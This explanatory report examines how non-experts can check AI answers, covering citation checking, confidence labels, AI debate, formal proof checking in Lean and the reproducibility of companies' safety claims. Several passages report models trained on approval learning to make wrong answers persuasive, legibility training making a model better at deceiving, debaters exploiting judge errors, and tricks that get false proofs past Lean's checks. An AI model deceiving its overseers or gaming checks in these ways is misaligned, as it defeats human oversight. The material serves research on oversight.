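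Many of those visits needed no check, and the researchers counted a click only if it was the user's next step and led to one of the first three sources. But the result is hard to reconcile with a third of users consistently clicking through. If everyone had seen the same number of summaries and a third of people had opened a source one time in ten, the click rate would have been over 3%.

People seldom open sources, even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates question nine chatbots and assess the accuracy of the replies. The instructions did not mention references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. Rates were highest on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22%, which often brings up a preview, and clicked on 12%. Satisfaction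 was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. The group was very small and the systems date from July 2025, so the exact percentages matter less than the low rates across all nine systems.

Checking was far more common in an experiment by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026). They paid 192 people to answer hard medical questions with an AI's help and put the links and a Google search panel on the same screen. Participants who saw the plain answers opened a link for just over half of the questions and searched for about a third, but still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant in the study reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got 50% right on questions with two possible answers.

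Many trained researchers also leave references unchecked. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 41.5% admitted copying ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited papers an AI suggested without reading them. Among 30 who reviewed other people's papers, 77% did not check the references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. When respondents came across a suspicious reference, 44% ignored it or looked into it without telling anyone. These are self-reports too, and people probably understate such habits.

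### Three questions about a citation

When a chatbot cites a source, a reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it says what the chatbot claims, and whether it is reliable.

Anyone can do the first check by opening the link or searching for the title. A title that turns up nowhere is a strong warning, though some genuine works are badly indexed. The check is quick for one reference but slow for many. Xu and colleagues ran software over 2.2 million references in published papers, and it flagged 2,530 that it could not match. A team of 16 needed about a month to check those by hand, and confirmed 739 as invalid. One faulty title appeared in 16 papers, probably because researchers had copied it from one another. Finding a reference in several places therefore doesn't prove that it is right.

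The second check is to find the passage and compare it with the claim. An untrained reader can usually do this for a quotation, a date or a plain statement in a news article. When the source is a technical paper, the reader has to delegate the check to someone who understands it, and a paywall can prevent the check altogether. This check matters because AI answers now nearly always include links. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models, when told to cite their sources, each did so in 85% to 98% of their answers. How often a model cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. Newsroom tests of chatbots and invented citations in court filings show the same failures where more is at stake.

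Reliability is the hardest of the three to establish. Ouyang and Narechania scored references with CRAAP, a checklist from library teaching that covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. They gave each item up to four points. An untrained reader can look up a page's date, see who wrote it and notice if its purpose is to sell something. Judging accuracy takes knowledge of the subject or a comparison with other sources, and a reader who compares sources still has to decide which to believe.

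A total score can also hide a source's main weakness. In one of their examples, a social media post by someone without credentials got full marks for being recent and relevant, one point for authority and two for accuracy. With three for purpose, it totals 14 out of 20. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.5.

### Do confidence marks help?

Because people check so little unless prompted, designers have tried adding signals of reliability to the answers. Many users want such signals, and participants in both Ryser's and Warren's studies asked for some kind of confidence score.

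In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the researchers marked some screenshots as high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high at 3.77 and those marked low at 3.62. The gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was almost the same size. The high mark raised ratings for wrong answers as well as right ones. A confidence mark can only be as useful as the score behind it, and language models are often overconfident.

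Users also disagree about what a confidence score means. In the interviews, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

Villavicencio and colleagues compared plain answers with three displays of the model's uncertainty: one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and shading on individual words. None of the displays made participants more accurate. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, participants opened a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, perhaps because they felt the scores had already checked the answer for them.

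Some findings are more positive. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped users catch errors. In another study it cites, marks on individual words reduced overreliance, but they often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their decisions about when to rely on the model.

### Do sources and explanations help?

Two studies appear to disagree about whether sources help people judge AI answers. In a large experiment with a nationally representative US sample, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that links and citations made people trust AI search more, even when the links were wrong or invented. But in the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones.

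Both results make sense if sources help the people who read them and only reassure everyone else. Warren and colleagues note that in the second study, participants who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Given the click rates in the browsing logs, sources probably reassure people more often than they help them.

Explanations have a similar weakness. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a study in which explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's prediction. Palod and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on their exam problems, with 25 people in each group.

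| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| The model's full working | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of the working | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's judgement. But in their figures, the full working also seems to have helped, since people who saw it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown, and each of those percentages comes from only about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54% to 47% could be chance.

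Participants were poor judges of which explanations to value. They most often said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards.

The most promising designs show the evidence next to the claim and flag inconsistencies between them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a chatbot that analyses records of what visitors do on a website. When users hover over a claim, they see the steps and results behind it, with any inconsistencies highlighted. In two online experiments, this made people doubt wrong claims more than no explanation or the program code did. Links to the evidence also tended to raise belief in correct claims. The researchers are cautious about how much difference this would make in real work. The method also works only for claims that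 a program can trace to data, which rules out most advice.

Layout has some influence even without such highlighting. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write short essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. Cards that appeared when users hovered over a citation made it easy to check sources while reading. When answers contained many citations, people who had the sources in a sidebar wrote essays that an automated system scored higher for critical thinking. Participants had to cite at least four sources, so the study provides little evidence about whether a sidebar would get people to check sources when nobody requires it.

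### How few errors reach the provider

A user who finds an error can correct it for herself, but the provider learns of it only if she reports it. The following example uses assumed values to show how many errors never reach the provider.

| Step | Assumed share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives answers | – | 1,000,000 |
| The answer is wrong | 1% | 10,000 |
| The user checks it | 10% | 1,000 |
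| The user notices the error | 50% | 500 |
| The user reports it | 10% | 50 |

Suppose users check 10% of an AI's answers, notice half of the errors in the answers they check, and report 10% of the errors they notice. For every 10,000 errors, users would miss 9,500 and the provider would receive 50 reports. The 10% checking rate is slightly above the highest rate of vote checking that Estonia had recorded among its online voters by 2024. If users checked only 1% of answers, the provider would receive five reports. If they checked 10% and reported every error they noticed, it would receive 500, or one for every 20 errors.

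The 50 reports would also be a poor sample of the wrong answers. The example assumes users are equally likely to check any wrong answer, but people who check answers that look odd will mostly report obvious mistakes. Some complaints would also be mistaken. If users wrongly complained about one in every 10,000 correct answers, the provider would receive 99 false reports, about twice the number of true ones.

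By the same figures, someone who asks ten questions a day and checks one of the answers would notice an error about once every 200 days, which might lead them to give up checking.

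## Can a non-expert check expert work with a machine's help?

Machines can help people judge answers they could not judge alone. AI systems can debate an answer, criticise it or present it more clearly, and a person then decides whether to accept it. In mathematics and software, an AI system can write its reasoning in a formal language for a small program to check step by step.

### How debate, critique and legibility training work

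In an AI debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged such debates on subjects that few people know well. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s supported exploratory research or restricted a market that already existed. (It restricted a market.) Each debate went as follows:

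1. The judge picked one of the two answers and said how confident she was.
2. The researchers assigned one answer to each debater. Both debaters were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.
3. Each debater wrote an opening argument of up to 100 words without seeing the other's.
4. Each read the transcript and replied, until both had taken three turns.
5. The judge read the whole exchange and picked again.

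Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the debate method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who can't assess a whole argument may still be able to assess one step once an opponent points it out. If one debater claims that no supersonic airliner ever flew, the other can name Concorde, which most judges will have heard of.

The premise fails if a false argument is so tangled that the opponent cannot show the judge where it goes wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work on debate rules that would reduce it.

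Critique is a simpler method, in which one model answers a question and another lists the faults in the answer. It helps because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. For example, a reader who wouldn't notice that line 40 of a calculation uses pounds instead of kilograms can see the mistake once the critic points out the line. But the critic can miss faults, so an empty list doesn't prove that the answer is right, and the critic can also object to things that are correct.

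Legibility training teaches a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. The small model first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded the large model in a helpful role for right solutions that the small model accepted, and in a deceptive role for wrong solutions that fooled it. The small model trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones, so the training also made the large model better at deceiving people.

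### Do human judges get better?

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They have the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right half the time.

Early results on debate depended on what the debaters knew that the judge did not. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates in 2022 failed to help judges answer questions about a long text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer unopposed. The study used both human and AI debaters, and more skilled debaters made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

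In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and helped more when the debaters were optimised to persuade. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate without the hidden text and found that it did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

A person who consults an AI about medicine or law can often look at the same sources as the AI but lacks the expertise to interpret them. Recent experiments have come closer to this situation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already held firm views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

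Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person judged one question with two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Help given | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
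| Debate, groups voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, groups voting, with confident members counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after reading a debate. Some of the 16-point gain may be due to the debate group's low starting point, since the group with a single adviser began ten points higher. When the researchers asked other judges about a related question instead of the one debated, 58.4% were right, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

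Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Judges who had read a debate and were at least 85% confident in their verdict were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the verdicts met that threshold. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

A user with no time to read debates might leave the judging to another AI. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues had less success: debate without planted beliefs raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

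### When training rewards persuasion

The judges in these experiments faced models that had not been trained to win their approval. But developers often do train models on human approval, by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for the ones they like. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and raters approve every right answer and half of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 80 approvals. The model could reach 90 in two ways that would look the same in the raters' approvals. It could solve 20 more problems, leaving 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, half of them approved. Or it could solve no more problems but make its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 30 of the 40.

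In 2024 Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and had people with limited time check the models' answers about long passages and their computer programs. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but they more often persuaded people that their answers were right. People approved more of the wrong answers than before.

Debate is meant to prevent this by giving a second system a reason to expose a convincing error. Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters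 also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. If a judge repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, both debaters can learn to exploit it, and the one defending the false answer has more need to do so.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that confirms a mathematical argument step by step, so persuasive writing has no effect on the verdict. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. This is a complete theorem in Lean, from a set of demonstrations by Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*:

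`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement stands between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after that sign. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, an instruction to work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, written S, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules:

*a* + 0 = *a*  
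*a* + S(*b*) = S(*a* + *b*)

Applying these rules to 2 + 2 gives S(2 + 1), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)), which is 4. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the two sides no longer match and Lean rejects the file. Sonny links to a website where anyone can try this without installing anything.

Longer proofs work in the same way, except that each step may also use theorems that Lean has already checked. Mathlib, a shared library, holds nearly 300,000 of them. Lean's kernel is the part that compares each step with the rules. In *Lean*, their lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel can check a proof without any understanding of the argument, just as a person can check a completed sudoku without knowing how it was solved.

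Formal proof checking suits AI systems, which produce long arguments quickly and make mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but nobody needs to read them all to know that the theorem follows.

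### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that the formal statement means the same as the English sentence in a press release. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In simplified form, such a version reads:

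For every even number *n* from 6 upwards, there are primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

Lean's whole numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every *n*, though to most readers it looks like another way of writing *p* + *q* = *n*.

| *n* | 3 + 3 − *n* in ordinary arithmetic | 3 + 3 − *n* in Lean | Do 3 and 3 really add up to *n*? |
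|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | No |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | No |

Karazoupis's version passed six kernel checks. Every step of the proof was valid, but the proof was unrelated to Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

Some mistakes in a statement are less dangerous. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The faulty version is false, so nobody could prove it, and that failure would alert its author. Failed attempts at a proof tend to expose mistakes that make a statement too strong, but not ones that make it too weak, since those only make the proof easier.

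Statements that are too weak also occur outside demonstrations. A public repository offered a Lean-checked proof that P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any puzzle whose solutions it can quickly check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) found that the Lean proofs were valid, but the theorems they proved did not imply P = NP. When the auditors ran the repository's program on some small puzzles that have no solution, it answered "UNDECIDED".

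Even an honest release can mislead people who assume that the Lean code covers each paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

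Checking a theorem's statement can also take a lot of work. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but the statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. He considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions were right, presumably because the theorem would probably be false if the groups were defined wrongly.

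### Faults in the checking

A message that a proof has passed can also mislead because of how someone ran the check. Sonny wrote seven small Lean files, and each produced the message "Build completed successfully". One was the genuine proof above. Of the other six, five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one contained the claim that 1 is prime.

| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
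| A misleading definition or type | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| An added assumption or an unfinished proof | 2 | Listing the assumptions |
| A step that bypasses the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel again separately |

Software can deal with the last two rows. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem relies on, which are assumptions taken without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. The security firm Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem by exploiting a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code that ran it. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the command exposed the trick by listing a fourth axiom, which amounted to trusting the compiler.

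Comparator, a program in Lean's package registry, combines several of these checks. The person checking supplies a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file that contains the statement without a real proof. The AI system's proof goes in a separate, untrusted file. Comparator tests whether that proof establishes the trusted statement using only the permitted axioms, and it can also run a second kernel.

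The kernel can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI to produce an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. The bug let a malicious file prove anything. Lean's developers issued a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes in Lean's *Language Reference* (2026), the attack worked even against Comparator. A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Checking a proof with independent kernels therefore makes it less likely that a false proof will pass, but does not rule it out. The same is true of checking an election count with software from rival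 parties.

Running the kernel can also take a more powerful computer than most people have. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he finished the check on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A sceptic might want someone to repeat the check on a machine that Anthropic doesn't control.

### What a lay person can confirm about a proof

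On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation would do. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that, for every small number ε, two kinds of game are NP-hard to tell apart if the variables can take enough different values: games in which some choice of values satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints, and games in which no choice satisfies more than ε. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

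The Lean version offered assurance before experts had understood the argument. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the released proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

A lay person can confirm that the Lean file is public and have anyone with the software run it and list its axioms. Someone who knows both Lean and complexity theory must confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, including the definition of NP-hard. If the formal version said "for some ε" where the conjecture says "for every ε", the theorem would be much weaker, and few lay readers would notice. Buzzard wrote in November that people had not yet done such checks systematically on OpenAI's release, though he had no reason to expect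 failures. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI offers Lean files for many of the proofs, but not all. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the company's warning that some results without Lean files "could have issues", and OpenAI has since retracted three papers that lacked them over a sign error.

In December Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, rules that move every point of an infinite-dimensional space, and asks whether each one must leave some smaller closed part of the space in place. Anthropic's AI model Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, on a Hilbert space, which has a notion of angle. Mathematicians had already found such operators in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a Lean proof about Banach spaces could have passed every proof-checking kernel without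 establishing anything new.

Outsiders checked this point within days. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how they rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separately written kernels, and found that it used only the three standard axioms. They also rewrote the statement using only Mathlib's definitions and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. As a further test, they removed "closed" from the problem, which changes the right answer, and the proof no longer passed. A lay person cannot judge this audit, but because the files are public, she can ask any mathematician to repeat it, which makes it a delegated check. Checking the statement still requires someone who knows how Mathlib defines a Hilbert space.

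For software, the statement is a specification, a formal description of what a program must or must not do. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. Suppose a developer publishes a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A lay person could have someone rerun the proof, and could read the claim in English and see that it doesn't cover larger inputs. A programmer who knows the program would have to vouch that the formal specification matches the English. The programmer would also have to judge whether memory errors are the danger that matters, because a program without them can still send a password to the wrong person.

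### What is left to trust

The reliability of a debate depends on how easily its judge is misled, whereas a proof checker gives the same verdict whoever runs it. People still have to examine the formal statement, but this can be done once on everyone's behalf, because the statement is public and the same for every reader. Someone who judges a debate well gives others only an opinion, but an expert who finds that Anthropic's theorem concerns Hilbert spaces settles that question for every later reader who trusts her or repeats her work.

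Proof checkers, however, only work on claims that someone can state exactly. No formal statement captures whether a summary is fair or a treatment suits a particular patient. So for most questions people ask chatbots, a machine can help a non-expert check the answer only by offering arguments and criticism.

The methods can also be combined, with a critic helping a lay person test a formal statement. In Karazoupis's example, the critic would only have to ask which two primes the proof gives as adding up to 20. The answer is 3 and 3, which a reader who knows no Lean can see is wrong.

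## Can anyone check a company's claims about how its system behaves?

Companies usually use a percentage to describe how an AI system behaves. For example, a company might say that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests or scores 90% on a test of medical knowledge. Such a figure summarises what the model did with one set of requests, so a proof checker can't confirm it, but anyone with the right records could recompute it. If those records were public, the claim would be universally verifiable, like the outcome of an election whose ballots anyone can recount.

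### What a stranger would need

To recompute a refusal rate, a stranger would need five things.

| Needed | Why the figure depends on it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Companies change models without changing the name |
| Prompts | A different wording can produce a different answer |
| Settings | These include how random the answers are, how long they may be and whether the model reasons first |
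| Scoring rule | A reply that refuses and then gives half the instructions could count either way |
| Raw outputs | Other people can score the original answers again |

Seemingly minor differences in which models are compared, how they are tested and how questions are worded can change a result. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the tests that both had taken. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. It had let GPT-4o reason step by step, but its figures for the other models came from tests without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others. *On Robustness and Reliability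 of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent answers to 15% to 30% of questions when researchers rephrased them.

An outsider who has the raw outputs and the scoring rule can recalculate a score without using the model. *Physics-R1* (2026), which tests models on olympiad physics problems, includes its scoring scripts, the exact instructions for the AI judge and the verdict on each answer. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, includes enough data to recalculate the totals but not the text of the models' answers. Recalculating a score can expose mistakes in the scoring or the arithmetic, but someone has to run the test again to find out whether the answers came from the named model.

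### One claim from a system card

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card's appendix, the model gave a harmless response to 97.84% of single requests that broke Anthropic's rules. An outsider trying to recompute that figure would have the following:

| Needed | What the stranger has |
|---|---|
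| Exact model version | The model's name |
| Prompts | Topics, such as self-harm and illegal drugs, but not the requests |
| Settings | The fact that each test was a single exchange |
| Scoring rule | The label "harmless", without the instructions for applying it |
| Raw outputs | Nothing |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 99.2%, 1.4 percentage points higher than Mythos Preview, which means that Mythos Preview failed more than two and a half times as often. Anthropic had also changed the test since its earlier cards. It added the category on drugs, split one category in two and merged two others, so the new figure and those in older cards come from different tests.

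Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use the same model as an example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They consider its release one of the most open at present, because Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. They still conclude that outsiders cannot reproduce the safety claims.

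Summaries in words are even harder to test. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1's results on a "standard set" of safety tests as "mixed" compared with an earlier model. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 calls that model's performance "comparable" to its predecessor's, on tests Anthropic had partly updated. A reader would need to know how large a difference Anthropic still counts as comparable. Access is another obstacle, because only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1 directly. The public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards.

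Some of the company's claims are much easier to check. To measure whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political views fairly, Anthropic used a test that it has released as open source. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides. A lay reader can look through the requests and judge whether the pairs are fair, and anyone with access to the model can run them.

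### How many published claims can outsiders check?

Chaudhury's audit took 61 claims from 16 public documents and scored each on six fields related to whether an outsider could reproduce it. Thirteen claims (21%) passed. The others failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was not fully described, or outsiders lacked access to what they would need to repeat the evaluation. The Anthropic examples contain all three problems.

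Thirteen out of 61, or about 21%, is a rough estimate. If the claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%, but the uncertainty is larger because claims from the same document tend to share the same faults. Chaudhury also devised the rubric for this audit. If another assessor disagreed about five borderline claims, the result could fall to 13% or rise to 30%. The audit, which Chaudhury presents as a proof of concept, is good evidence that outsiders can verify only a minority of such claims, but weak evidence that the share is one in five. A claim that fails the audit may still be true.

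A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, gave a higher figure. Mahule used a three-point scale to rate 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models in the same way. Mahule judged 38.1% of all the claims well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. "Well supported" may be an easier standard than "directly verifiable", since a claim can have good evidence that outsiders couldn't recompute.

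*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used software to check about 50,000 published results for missing settings. It found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to run the test again, usually the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. This standard is stricter than Chaudhury's in one respect, because a result fails if even one setting is missing. For the 180 combinations of model and test where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had supplied none. The software may have missed settings that a developer published somewhere the database didn't cover.

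Second parties rarely repeated tests, and 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. Of 181 comparisons between different organisations' scores on the same measure, 94 showed a gap larger than the researchers' 5% threshold. Among all combinations that more than one party had reported, however, only 7.2% showed such a gap, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results one compares.

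A non-expert can at least find out whether a score comes with enough information to check it. Reuel and colleagues built a public website that offers a plain-language view of each result, with notes such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." According to a guide on the site from EvalEval, the research coalition behind it, about 3% of scores have complete documentation.

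### Why developers withhold their tests

Developers have a good reason to keep some test questions private. If the questions appear online, later models may train on them, and a high score could then reflect memorization. *QuArch* (2025), a test about computer architecture, therefore restricts access, encrypts its answers and never releases some of its questions.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the test itself. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, cites an outside analysis concluding that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Outsiders can find such errors only if they can read the questions and answers.

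The risk of leakage doesn't justify withholding the scoring rule, the settings or the questions from a test that a company no longer uses. Developers could also report how much of their training data overlaps with public tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately reported this overlap.

Preventing misuse is sometimes a stronger reason to withhold evidence. It would be dangerous to publish requests that had tricked a model into explaining how to make a weapon, along with the model's answers. Publishing most refusals, or the rules for scoring them, carries far less risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose publishing test materials by default and showing dangerous ones to a confidential panel, which would state publicly whether the evidence is adequate. If a company couldn't show its evidence even to the panel, it could mention the result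 but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. Their proposal covers papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, so it would not apply to system cards. Confidential review would also leave the public relying on expert testimony.

Companies also cite trade secrets, which *Don't Trust the Process* lists with privacy and security among the common justifications for limiting outsiders' access. A competitor could learn a lot from a company's training data but very little from the temperature used in a safety test or the company's definition of a refusal. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason to withhold most of what an outsider needs to check the company's claims.

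### What a score can show

Even a score that anyone can recompute may not support the conclusion a company draws from it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), suggests asking what the company claims, what it tested and whether the two match.

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those sciences. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialist questions in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It doesn't establish that the model reasons like a graduate student, though some developers have drawn that conclusion. To support it, those developers would need results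 from other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and evidence that the scores agree with those on established tests.

A lay reader can often compare the headline with the description of the test. Chan gives similar advice and adds that the specific figures in press releases are almost always correct, even when the headlines mislead.

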